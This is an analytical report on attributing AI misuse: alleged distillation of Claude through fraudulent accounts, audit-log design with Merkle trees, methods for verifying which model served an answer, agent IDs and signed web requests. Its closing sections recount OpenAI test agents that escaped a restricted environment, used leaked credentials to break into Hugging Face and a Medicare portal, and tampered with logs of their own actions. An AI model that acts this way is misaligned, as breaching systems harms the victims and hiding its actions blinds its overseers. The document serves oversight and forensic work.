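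Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so the labs went through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, another took its place.

A second report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), followed in September. It accused at least seven Chinese labs, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), and its numbers were far larger than those in the first report.

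| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu | Not accused | Over 3.4 million, June and July |

The failure came in identity proofing, before any credential was checked. Nothing in these reports suggests that anybody defeated the credential check itself. The accounts were fraudulent, but Anthropic had opened them, so their credentials presumably worked as they should. In February Anthropic said it had strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters exploited most. The larger campaigns came after that. The stricter checks clearly did not stop the copying, though there might have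 been even more without them, and better detection could explain part of the increase.

Limits on each account would not have helped much either. Infobae reports that Moonshot sent about 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts in ten days, an average of fewer than six a day per account. An ordinary person asking for help with e-mails could use more. Zhipu's accounts were busier: 273 of them handled 770,609 exchanges in ten days, or about 280 a day each. A counter like the one Das proposes would have the same weakness if it counted each account separately.

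OpenAI's rule of one organisation per person would raise the cost considerably, since 5,380 verified accounts would need 5,380 people with documents. But a reseller could pay people to verify, and the rule protects only the services for which OpenAI requires verification. The FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said in September that Chinese companies also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). Stricter verification of API customers would not affect shared subscriptions.

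Moonshot's 300,000 requests are also the clearest case of one deployer secretly serving another's model. According to Anthropic, the requests came from customers of Moonshot's own model, Kimi, and Moonshot forwarded them to Claude and presented Claude's answers to the customers as Kimi's. The accounts Anthropic saw were mostly in Singapore and Japan. Infobae writes that the customers did not know, but Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't tell whether Moonshot had informed them. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek did something similar. Some of the forwarded exchanges contained sensitive information from individuals and large companies. End-user identifiers would not have exposed the arrangement, because Moonshot would have filled them in.

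All the exchange counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses, and they aren't entirely consistent. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* reported that Anthropic, in a June letter to two US senators, attributed 28.8 million exchanges and 25,000 accounts to Alibaba between April and June. By September, Anthropic was attributing 151 million exchanges and just over 3,500 accounts to Alibaba, for a period only a month later. The two counts may cover different groups of accounts, since all the accounts in the September count used the same fixed prompt.

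The US agencies and OpenAI support the general charge. The agencies named six companies and wrote of "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges", according to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026). Just Security reported that OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

The accused companies have said little. None of the three named in February had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. In June, Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). In September, AP got no immediate reply from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot or Z.ai, the name Zhipu uses abroad.

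China's Ministry of Commerce called the US agencies' claims groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The description of distillation is fair, but it doesn't explain the fraudulent accounts.

Anthropic identified the labs by studying how the accounts behaved. It compared network addresses, noticed shared payment methods and synchronised timing, and matched details in the requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In DeepSeek's case, it says it traced accounts to individual researchers. Anthropic had these records because the requests ran through its own servers. A developer has no such records when its published weights run on someone else's machine.

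## Logging usage

When a deployer runs published weights on their own machine, the only detailed record of how people use the model is whatever log the deployer keeps. An investigator can work from that log only if each entry contains enough detail to follow up. Even a detailed log can mislead if someone edits it or if the software records something false.

### What each entry should contain

Suppose an AI agent sent a fraudulent e-mail at 14:05, and an investigator has traced it to a company that runs the agent on its own servers. The investigator will want to know which request led to the e-mail, who made it, and which model answered. A useful log entry would record the time, the deployer, the user, the model and its configuration, a request ID, any tool calls, and either the content of the exchange or a hash of it.

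The deployer's name matters in a log entry once the entry leaves the company, for example when an investigator combines logs from several firms in a chain of deployers. In the deployer's own log the name seems redundant, and TechTarget's checklist for corporate security chiefs, *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs*, leaves it out. A pseudonym is enough to identify the user, such as the safety identifier that OpenAI recommends. The deployer can keep the list that links pseudonyms to people separately, under tighter access.

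A model's name is too vague for the fourth field, because a deployer can change the weights or the settings and keep the name. A hash of the weights is better, but the same weights can give different answers under different software. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), a paper on proving what a model computed, lists further details that a registry has to specify, including the version of the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), the rules for choosing tokens, and the version of the serving software. To rerun a request, an auditor also needs the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in an answer.

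Alongside each request ID, the log should record the ID of whatever triggered the request. One instruction to an agent can set off dozens of model calls and tool calls, and the agent may hand part of the job to another agent. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe each hand-off as a potential gap in accountability, and point out that a series of individually authorised steps can add up to something nobody approved. Without the triggering IDs, an investigator would have to guess which log entries belong together.

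TechTarget also recommends logging errors, interventions by human operators, and changes to the model, with the name of whoever made them. Logging model changes would help on servers like the open Ollama machines, where a visitor can replace the model without the owner noticing. TechTarget also recommends recording the model's reasoning, but this is often impossible. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) note in *IMMACULATE* that companies such as OpenAI hide a model's intermediate reasoning from API customers while charging for it. A deployer that builds on such an API therefore has no reasoning to log.

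### The nearest thing to a standard

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises the names and formats of monitoring data, so one tool can read data from many programs. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers calls to AI models. A "span" is a timed record of one operation, such as a model call or a tool call, and each span can point to the span that caused it. The table compares the seven fields with the conventions.

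| Field | What a useful entry records | What OpenTelemetry provides |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Start and end of the request | Start and end of the span |
| Deployer | Verified name or certificate | No specific field for a model call |
| User | Pseudonym | No specific field; a conversation ID where available |
| Model and configuration | Hash of the weights, software versions, settings, seed | Model names and settings; the seed if the caller sent one; no hash of the weights |
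| Request ID | The request's own ID and that of its trigger | ID of the response, and links between spans |
| Tool calls | Tool, arguments and result | Tool name recommended; arguments and result only if the deployer opts in |
| Content | Full text or a hash | Full text only if the deployer opts in; no hash |

The only fields required in every record of a model call are the kind of operation and the provider's name. The provider's name may be wrong, because it is based on the recording program's "best knowledge" and many services copy OpenAI's interface but run other companies' models. A record could therefore have both required fields, filled in as "chat" and "openai", even though OpenAI was not involved in producing the answer.

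OpenTelemetry advises against recording prompts and answers by default because they are large and sensitive. For production systems with heavy traffic or sensitive data, it recommends storing the text separately, with its own access controls, and putting only a reference in the span. This is close to what an audit log needs, but the conventions still list a common format for those references as a "TODO".

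OpenTelemetry's conventions serve engineers who want to find out why a system is slow or failing. A sample of requests is often enough for that, and monitoring tools commonly discard the rest to save money. An audit log that kept one request in a hundred would probably miss the request that produced the fraudulent e-mail. A deployer who wants to use OpenTelemetry for audits has to turn sampling off or use the optional hook for storing text, which is supposed to run whether or not the tool keeps the span.

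The format is also still changing. In June 2026 the project moved its AI conventions to a separate repository, which had no official release as of 21 August (Wang 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*). The conventions are still marked "Development". Before the move, the project told existing tools to keep using the older version of the conventions unless the deployer opted into the new one, so two deployers who follow the conventions can produce logs with different fields.

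### How much storage a log takes

Storage is rarely a good reason to avoid logging. If we assume, for illustration, that a deployer handles one million requests a day, with an average of 2,000 tokens per request (prompt and answer together) and 4 bytes per token, its logs would grow by about 8 GB of uncompressed text a day.

- Full text: 1,000,000 × 2,000 × 4 bytes = 8 GB a day, or 1.44 TB over 180 days.
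- Metadata only, at 500 bytes an entry: 1,000,000 × 500 bytes = 0.5 GB a day, or 90 GB over 180 days.

The 180-day period is close to the six-month minimum that EU law sets for some AI logs. The full text would fit on one 2 TB disk, not counting backups. The metadata takes a sixteenth of the space, and its 500 bytes leave room for separate 32-byte hashes of the prompt and the answer.

Agents could greatly increase the first figure. A model usually receives the whole conversation again with each request, so a log of complete prompts stores the first message of a ten-step task ten times. A deployer can avoid most of this duplication by storing each message once and referring to it by its hash.

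### Hash chains and Merkle trees

TechTarget says that audit logs must be immutable except for additions, but doesn't explain how to achieve this. A deployer who controls the disk can always change the logs stored on it, but hash chains and Merkle trees let other people detect the change.

In a hash chain, the logging software computes each hash from the new entry and the previous hash together:

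hash of entry *n* = H(hash of entry *n* − 1, entry *n*)

In a hash-chained log, changing entry 500 changes its hash, which changes the hash of entry 501, and so on to the end of the log. The person who changed the entry can recompute all the later hashes, probably within seconds, so that the log looks consistent. Anyone who saved the final hash beforehand can still detect the change, because the new final hash won't match the saved one. The chain therefore protects the log only if somebody outside the deployer's control has a copy of a recent hash.

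Checking one entry against a saved hash is slow with a chain, because the checker has to work through everything logged between the two. A Merkle tree makes this much faster. The software hashes every entry, combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then pairs up the results, and continues until a single hash, the root, is left. With four entries A, B, C and D, the root is

H( H(hash A, hash B), H(hash C, hash D) )

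To prove that C is in the log, the deployer supplies C, the hash of D, and the combined hash of A and B. The investigator hashes C, combines that hash with the hash of D, combines the result with the hash for A and B, and checks that the final hash matches the saved root. The deployer doesn't have to reveal the text of the other three entries.

Each level of pairing halves the number of hashes, so a million entries need about 20 levels (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). A proof contains one 32-byte hash per level, or 640 bytes for 20 levels. Doubling the log to two million entries adds one hash to the proof.

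The deployer also has to send the root to an outsider, and it can still rewrite anything it has logged since it last sent one. If it sends a root once a day, it has up to a day to change an embarrassing entry. It could also send different roots to different people, who would find out only by comparing them.

A Merkle tree can't reveal a request that the deployer never logged. One remedy is to send the caller a hash of the log entry with each answer, so that the caller can later demand proof that the entry is in the tree. This works when the caller has a complaint, but a caller who used the model for fraud has no reason to report that their requests are missing from the log.

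### Entries that were false when written

A log can pass all these checks and still be wrong. If the software writes "model A" while a cheaper model B produces the answers, the Merkle tree preserves the false entry. If Moonshot forwarded its customers' requests to Claude, as Anthropic alleges, a log at Moonshot that listed every answer as Kimi's would be false even if nobody had altered it.

False entries can also be honest mistakes. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) mention a bug at Anthropic that for weeks stopped its software from choosing the most likely tokens and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts. They also report that some companies serving the open model Kimi K2 scored only 61 to 72% similarity to a reference version on a rough measure of how the model called tools. Any of these companies could have logged the right model name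 and settings in good faith.

An auditor can run a logged request again and compare the answers, but a correct rerun often gives a different answer. Computers round off numbers as they add them, so the result depends slightly on the order of the additions, which varies with the type of GPU and with how many other requests the server is handling. A tiny difference can change which token the model picks, and everything after that token may then be different. In one test that Karvonen and colleagues cite, 1,000 runs of the same prompt on the same software produced 80 different answers, even though the model always picked its most likely token. *Hawkeye* (2026) also concludes that an auditor can't verify an output just by looking for an exact match.

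### Rerunning a sample of outputs

Karvonen and colleagues avoid this problem by checking one token at a time. Their method, Token-DiFR, requires the prompt, the logged answer, the weights, the settings and the random seed. The auditor runs the whole logged answer through a trusted copy of the model in a single pass, which is often three to five times faster than generating it. Because the auditor uses the logged tokens instead of generating new ones, a small difference at one token doesn't affect the checks on later tokens.

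At each position, the auditor computes the model's score for every possible token and adds the random noise that the seed produces, just as the server should have done. The token with the highest total is the one the server should have chosen. If ℓ is a token's score, *g* its noise and *T* the temperature (the setting that controls how random the answers are), the gap is

gap = (ℓ + *T* × *g* for the expected token) − (ℓ + *T* × *g* for the logged token)

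The gap is zero when the two tokens match, which happened for over 98% of tokens on correctly configured servers. Rounding errors occasionally cause small gaps, while a wrong model causes larger and more frequent ones. The auditor averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with the range found on servers known to be correct.

The tests covered three open models of 8 to 30 billion parameters. The cheat auditors most commonly look for is quantization, which means storing the model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory and money. Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantization within 300 tokens, scoring above 0.999 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Detecting a subtler change, which compressed only the model's working memory, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

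When the correct servers used a mixture of GPUs, the method was unreliable at detecting the smallest changes to one of the models, Qwen3-30B-A3B, such as a temperature of 1.1 instead of the advertised 1.0, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. It could reliably detect that temperature change when the auditor used the same hardware and software as the server. An accurate record of the server's configuration lets the auditor match it, which makes the later check more sensitive.

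Token-DiFR adds no work for the server, and the auditor can check a small sample. Rerunning one request in a thousand would add less than 0.1% to the total computation. But the auditor needs the prompt and the answer, so a log that contains only hashes can't support this check unless somebody else kept the text. The log also has to include the seed, and OpenTelemetry's field for it covers only seeds that the caller supplies.

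### Auditing models with secret weights

Outsiders can't use Token-DiFR on Claude or GPT models because they don't have the weights. In theory, the company could send a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that it ran the right model without revealing anything about the weights. One such system took 803 seconds to prove a single pass of a model with 13 billion parameters. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days, plus 23 days of preparation.

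Guo and colleagues make proofs practical by requiring very few of them. The company publishes a hash that commits it to one model. With every answer, it sends a hash of the scores behind each choice of token. An auditor sends requests that look like any customer's, waits for the answers, and only then reveals who it is and demands proof. The company must then prove how far the recorded scores are from those of the model it committed to. It can't replace the scores, because the auditor already has their hash.

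In tests on four open models, the extra recording reduced the server's throughput by 0.3 to 1.0%. Producing a proof took 400 to 900 times as long as answering the request, which is tolerable if only a few thousand requests among billions need proofs. The prototype computed its proofs in a protected area of an Intel processor, so it still relied on trusted hardware, though not on special GPUs. The abstract describes the method as working without trusted hardware.

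The method's chance of catching a single dishonest answer depends on the kind of cheating. It flagged 42 to 99% of answers when the server used a smaller model, but only 1.3 to 10.3% when the server used 8-bit quantization. Low detection rates are still enough to catch a company that cheats often. If one in ten answers is dishonest and the method detects 1% of those, about 3,000 audits give a 95% chance of at least one detection.

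The false-alarm rate is less certain. None of the honest answers in the tests set off an alarm, but there were only thousands of them, too few to measure a very rare event. A statistical model fitted to the most extreme honest results gave an estimated rate below 1 in 100,000. As a precaution, the paper proposes letting a company fail three of the 3,000 daily audits before any conclusion is drawn.

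*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that many audit methods depend on privileged access or on providers that report the model's identity accurately. A reseller's customer has no such cooperation. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use only ordinary requests. They ask a reseller's service many times to make simple choices, such as picking a random number or a colour. Models differ in which answers they give most often, so the auditor can compare the pattern of answers with that from a trusted service.

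An audit takes 250 requests and costs between $0.003 and $0.048. Reported detection rates are high across 240 pairs of advertised and substituted models. The test is set to reject about one honest service in twenty, so a single failure is weak evidence. A reseller that adds its own instructions to the prompt can also fail while serving the right model. A dishonest reseller can pass by recognising the audit questions and sending them to the advertised model.

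| Method | What the auditor needs | Reported accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and colleagues | Weights, text, settings and seed | 4-bit quantization almost always detected within 300 tokens | No extra work for the server; one fast pass for the auditor |
| Guo and colleagues | The company's cooperation | 42–99% of answers from a smaller model flagged; 1.3–10.3% with 8-bit quantization | 0.3–1.0% of throughput; slow proofs for a small sample |
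| Miao and colleagues | Ordinary access, plus a trusted service for comparison | High detection rates; about 5% false alarms by design | 250 requests, under $0.05 |

The last two methods are good at catching a company that routinely cheats customers. They are little use to the investigator with the fraudulent e-mail, because a deployer could falsify the one log entry the investigator cares about and answer every other request honestly. Token-DiFR can test that entry directly if the log contains the text and the seed, and the answer is long enough.

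*Seal, Then Sample* warns that proof of a correct rerun isn't evidence that the original run took place. A deployer could invent a request, run it through the right model a month later and add it to a log with a false date, and a rerun would still match. Roots that outsiders received at the time guard against this, because the deployer can't insert an entry under an old root.

### What hosted services keep

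Hosted services keep their own logs, and customers have limited control over them. Providers revise their terms often, but the standard terms for business customers in 2025 were roughly as follows.

| Service | Kept by default | Who could read it | Who could get zero retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days, to monitor abuse | Authorised staff and contractors | Customers that OpenAI approved |
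| Anthropic API | Up to 30 days; up to two years if flagged for a violation | Authorised staff, mainly to enforce its rules | Customers with a separate agreement |
| Microsoft's Azure OpenAI | Up to 30 days, to monitor abuse | Authorised Microsoft staff | Customers approved for modified monitoring |
| Amazon Bedrock | No prompts or answers | Only the customer, if it turned on its own log | Everyone, by default |

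A promise to delete logs protects customers less than never storing them, because a court can block the deletion. In May 2025, a US court hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, and the order stayed in force until September. It did not affect API customers with zero retention, because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve.

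Zero retention also removes evidence. If a company with zero retention builds a product on a hosted model, its own log may be the only lasting copy of what its users asked. The approval process makes sense because the provider is much less able to investigate a customer afterwards and has to trust it more in advance.

### Privacy and breaches

Someone who stole the full-text log in the storage example after 180 days would have 180 million readable exchanges. Insiders are a risk too, since a curious administrator could look up a colleague. Metadata is safer, but it can still show that one person used a clinic's chatbot at 3 a.m. every day.

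Hashing the content removes the readable text. An investigator who has the fraudulent e-mail can hash it and look for a match, but the search fails if even a comma has changed. As with hashed e-mail addresses, the software should add a value before hashing, but here it should generate a random value for each text and store it with the text, away from the main log. To honour a deletion request, the deployer can then delete the text and its random value. The hash stays in the Merkle tree, so the tree remains valid, and without the random value nobody can use the hash to test guesses.

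For text that the deployer keeps, encryption with separate key holders is the strongest protection. The serving software holds only a public key, so it can encrypt log entries but not decrypt them. The matching private key is split between, for example, the deployer and an outside auditor, and neither can decrypt anything alone. A thief who breaks into the server can read only the requests in progress. However, the deployer's engineers can't look at a failed request without asking the auditor, so many deployers would be tempted to keep a second, unprotected log of the same text for debugging.

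Deleting logs sooner leaves less for a thief to take, but some misuse takes a long time to discover. The copying campaigns that Anthropic described in September began in May. With a 30-day retention limit, the text of the May requests would have been gone by the end of June.

A deployer can also analyse its log in aggregate, for example by counting requests by topic and hiding any group too small to be anonymous. This would reveal a sudden rise in phishing requests without anybody reading a conversation. Aggregate analysis can't show who was responsible, so it is best used to decide when opening particular entries is justified.

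Much of what Anthropic used to link the fraudulent accounts was metadata, which is a reason to keep metadata longer than content. If the deployer in the example kept encrypted text for 30 days and metadata for 180, it would store 240 GB of text and 90 GB of metadata, less than a quarter of the size of the full-text log. After the first 30 days, though, nobody could rerun an answer to check which model had produced it.

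## Identifiers and signatures attached to outputs and actions

A deployer's log helps investigators only if they know which deployer to ask. In the fraudulent e-mail example, somebody had already traced the message to a company. Chan and colleagues want to make such tracing easier by having AI systems carry an ID that can be read by the people and websites interacting with them.

### What an ID would contain

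An ID in the proposal consists of an identifier and a set of attributes. The identifier is a unique string for one instance of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session. It joins a code for the system to a code for the session, so two people using the same version of ChatGPT would have identifiers that start the same way and end differently.

An attribute can be almost any information about the instance, such as incidents it has caused, safety test results, the standing instructions it works under, or other instances it has started. Attributes can also be narrow or broad; for example, an incident record might cover one session, one user, or every case in which a particular version of GPT-4 caused trouble at a hospital.

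The paper suggests starting by linking each ID to a system card (a document describing the system and its tests), a database of incidents, and the IDs of any parent and child instances. This list omits the deployer's name, which the paper mentions elsewhere as an example of an attribute. The deployer's name is the most important attribute for tracing an output to whoever runs the model, and a system card can't replace it when many companies run the same model.

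The parent-child links are meant for agents that delegate. In one of the paper's scenarios, a user tells an agent to make scam phone calls, and the agent starts many sub-agents, perhaps with different deployers. The telephone company stores each sub-agent's ID with the record of its call. When victims complain, the police can follow the links back to the original agent and its user. According to the paper, the police could probably also find them by tracing network addresses through internet providers, so the IDs might only save time.

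### Who could see which attributes

An instance's user, a website it visits, or another agent would receive the ID while dealing with the instance. A website might get it as a field in a request, and a user might see it by hovering over an icon. Auditors and regulators would usually get it later, from records.

Recipients of an ID shouldn't all see the same attributes. If an ID includes the user's verified identity, perhaps only government authorities should see that attribute. It is harder to decide who should see standing instructions, because they can contain private information, yet a recipient may reasonably want to know whether they include a jailbreak (text that gets a model to ignore its safety rules). A deployer could answer that question without sharing the instructions. But once a recipient has an attribute, it is difficult to stop them from passing it on.

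Even a bare identifier can reduce a user's privacy. If a personal assistant shows the same ID to every website for a year, the websites can combine their records and learn a lot about its user, much as advertisers do with cookies. Chan and colleagues also worry that services would use IDs to rank users and turn some away unfairly. Changing the identifier often would reduce tracking but would also help a misbehaving agent return to a site that had blocked it.

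### Tampering, ID spoofing and instance spoofing

A travel website might receive an ID stating that company A runs the agent making a booking. The paper lists three ways an attacker could have faked that ID.

In tampering, someone changes the ID on its way to the website. The encryption that already protects ordinary web traffic prevents this.

In ID spoofing, an attacker creates a new ID and claims that company A issued it. Company A can defend against this by signing its IDs with a certified key.

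In instance spoofing, an attacker copies a genuine ID from company A and attaches it to another agent. Signing only the ID doesn't prevent this, because company A's signature is still valid on the copy. The signature must also cover the particular output or request, for example by including its hash, so that the check fails if the attacker attaches the copied ID to a different one.

Even with all three defences, the website still has to decide whether to trust company A, which may have made a mistake. For example, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the original system card, so even a correctly signed ID would have led readers to an outdated document. The paper also warns that people could be falsely accused if investigators relied on IDs that attackers had faked, and it advises against treating an ID as conclusive evidence.

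### Issuing IDs, especially on self-hosted servers

A company that runs its own chat service can create an identifier whenever a user starts a new chat. Chan and colleagues would let a reopened chat keep its identifier. If a user regenerates an answer and continues from both versions, each branch would get its own identifier, linked to the original. Users can easily get around this scheme. Pasting an old conversation into a new chat leaves no link between the two, and a user who combines two hosted models in their own program creates a system that neither deployer can see.

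For people who run their own models, the paper proposes only the automatic service described earlier, modelled on Let's Encrypt. Serving software would be poorly suited to creating session identifiers, because it usually handles each request as a new job without tracking which session it belongs to. The application or a gateway would have to supply the identifier, which the serving software could then sign along with the answer.

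An automatic ID, like a Let's Encrypt certificate, would prove very little about who the deployer is, and a hobbyist may not even have a web address to check. But if websites began to require IDs, hobbyists without them could be locked out of services or forced to use a commercial deployer, as Chan and colleagues note. This is one reason the paper recommends only limited experiments for now.

### Signed metadata on files

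The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), founded in 2021 by Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others, publishes a standard for attaching signed statements to images, video and other files. Such a statement can contain or point to an ID in Chan and colleagues' sense, though it isn't one itself.

When an image generator that supports the standard finishes a picture, it writes a list of statements, such as which program was used and that the picture was made by an AI model. It adds a hash of the image data to the list, hashes each statement, collects those hashes in one record and signs the record. The statements, record and signature form a "manifest", which the generator stores in the file with the signer's certificate. A viewer's software later recomputes the hashes, verifies the signature and checks whether the certificate comes from an authority on a trusted list.

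If someone alters the picture or moves the manifest to a different picture, the image hash no longer matches. This kind of binding prevents instance spoofing. An editing program that supports the standard can add a second manifest that refers to the first, so the file contains a history of its changes.

The certificate names the signer, who may not be the deployer the public deals with. If a start-up's product creates pictures through OpenAI's API, OpenAI signs them, and the start-up's name appears only if the start-up adds its own manifest. Someone who runs an image model at home can sign with a certificate they made themselves, but viewers will see the signer listed as unknown.

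By the end of 2025, many companies were writing these manifests, but far fewer were showing them to the public. OpenAI had been adding them to generated images since early 2024 and later added them to videos from its Sora model. Adobe, Google and camera makers including Leica, Sony and Nikon also used them. In September 2025, Nikon revoked its certificates after a photographer got one of its cameras to put a valid signature on a picture that the camera hadn't taken.

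A manifest is easy to remove. A screenshot doesn't include it, and many programs and social networks delete metadata when they process a file. In October 2025, the *Washington Post* uploaded a Sora video with its manifest to eight social platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any sign that the video was not real. Removing the manifest also removes the signer's name, the history and any ID it contained. The file then looks like one that never had a manifest, so a missing manifest is not evidence that a person made the picture. The standard allows the signer to keep a copy of the manifest online and find it again through a watermark in the picture, if the watermark survives.

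A signed manifest is even easier to separate from text. vLLM could return one with each answer, alongside its system fingerprint, but anyone who copies the answer into an e-mail leaves the manifest behind.

### Signed web requests

An agent that books a flight or fills in a form produces requests rather than files. Websites have traditionally recognised automated visitors by a name in each request, which any program can fill in as it likes, and by network address, which unrelated customers of a cloud company may share. The IETF set up a working group on web bot authentication in 2025 to develop something better, based on an existing standard for signing web requests. The basic design works like this:

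1. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys and publishes the public key at a fixed location on its own web domain.
2. Before each request, the agent's browser or gateway adds the address of that location, a label for the key, and the times at which the signature starts and expires.
3. It signs this information together with the name of the website it is about to visit.
4. The website, or a company that filters traffic for it, fetches the public key and checks the signature, the times and the name.
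5. The website then applies its own rules. It might admit the agent, slow it down or turn it away.

In its simplest form, the signature covers the website's name but not the page or the content of the request. Someone who captured the signature could attach it to a different request to the same website until it expired. The operator can prevent this by signing more of the request and including a single-use number.

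A valid signature shows that whoever controls a certain domain sent the request. It doesn't identify the session, the user or the model, so the website would have to ask the operator, who would need a log to find them. Anyone can take part for the price of a domain name, including someone who runs a model at home or a fraudster, who can buy another domain after websites block the last one.

By the end of 2025, the design was still a draft, but some large companies were already using it. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signed its requests, and Cloudflare, which filters traffic for millions of websites, verified them. Amazon was testing signatures in a browser it offers to agent developers, and Visa had based a scheme for shopping agents on the design.

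Signatures on requests also get lost, usually after they have been verified. Ordinary web server logs don't keep them, so a website that verifies a signature and then discards it has no record of it to show an investigator later. If an agent posts a comment on a social network, the network may have received a signature, but readers see only the comment. Chan and colleagues suggest that the network show the agent's ID behind a small icon, and that a bank pass an agent's ID on to the other party to a payment.

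vLLM wouldn't sign any of these requests, because it doesn't send them. It returns text asking for a web page, and a separate program fetches the page. The hook for signing belongs in that program or in a gateway through which its traffic passes.

### How OpenAI and Hugging Face traced the July intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. Tracing the attack to OpenAI took more than a week, even though both companies had detailed records.

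Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack on the company's systems to an autonomous agent system. The agents were in those systems between 11 and 13 July. The company had a record of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions and had reconstructed the sequence of events, but it still didn't know which model had powered the agents, or even whether the model was hosted or downloaded.

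OpenAI was responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. According to its technical report, published in August, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to 16 July, based on a talk that OpenAI gave before the report came out.

On 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity in the company's research systems. Staff connected it to a cybersecurity test but saw no link to Hugging Face. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials in the files they had collected and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of its own incident. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same account at a third company that OpenAI was investigating.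 OpenAI announced its agents' involvement on 21 July.

The ten days in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* run from the start of the attack to the confirmation. According to OpenAI's dates, the company told Hugging Face on 20 July, nine days after the agents first got in and four days after the public disclosure.

### Which hook would have shortened the delay

Signed requests would probably not have helped. OpenAI ran the test in an environment that was supposed to have no direct internet access. Other research work that needed web pages was permitted to get them through a centrally controlled internal service, which would have been the natural place to add a signature, but the agents in the cybersecurity test reached the internet another way. An agent's requests are signed only if they pass through the program that holds the key. If the agent writes its own program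 or finds another way out, its requests are unsigned, whether or not it is trying to hide. Giving the agent the key would be worse, since it could then sign anything.

These agents also used other people's accounts, whose credentials had leaked onto the internet. Even if Hugging Face had required an ID from every agent, their requests could have passed as those of human customers. Some of the agents were also hiding what they had done. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations that OpenAI asked to study the incident, found "a large project to tamper with the logs of their own actions", as they told Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

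Identifiers that nobody had designed for the purpose eventually linked the two investigations. If the companies had compared them when OpenAI first made contact on 17 July, they could have saved up to three days. They could have exchanged hashes of the stolen credentials without revealing any secrets, because such credentials are usually too long and random to guess. But OpenAI hadn't yet collected the files that contained the credentials, and it had no particular reason to suspect its own agents.

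OpenAI's records of its models' outputs could have saved the most time. Every step the agents took began as text that a model generated on OpenAI's machines, whichever route the resulting request then took, so a log next to the model covers actions that a signature at the network's edge misses. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, but nobody had read the relevant records in time. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring, which checks agents' reasoning and actions automatically, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, though it made this estimate after it knew what to look for.

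Better records might not have been enough. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had traced an earlier alert to the same kind of test, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. They knew whose agents were involved but misjudged how serious the activity was.

Separate credentials for each agent would have made the later reconstruction easier. Many of OpenAI's research jobs shared one credential for an internal server by design, so the credential couldn't show which agent had done what. METR and Redwood identified about 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages, roughly 700 of which joined the attack. Instance IDs are meant to tell that many agents apart, but the surrounding system has to assign them, and one of the leading agents had chosen its own name.

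The investigation also depended on OpenAI being an identifiable company that was examining its own systems. If the agents had run on downloaded weights on rented machines, there might have been no second investigation to match against, leaving Hugging Face with only network addresses and stolen accounts.

### The Medicare portal case

In June 2026, another internal OpenAI agent got into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. This time the victim didn't know about the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on e-mails and text messages that the government later released.

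An OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending reached non-public files early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. It began that review partly because of the Hugging Face attack, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files* (2026). OpenAI did not e-mail Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until 10 September.

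| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents gained access | 11 July | 19 June |
| Victim noticed | By 16 July, without knowing who was responsible | Only after OpenAI's e-mail |
| OpenAI connected it to its agents | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
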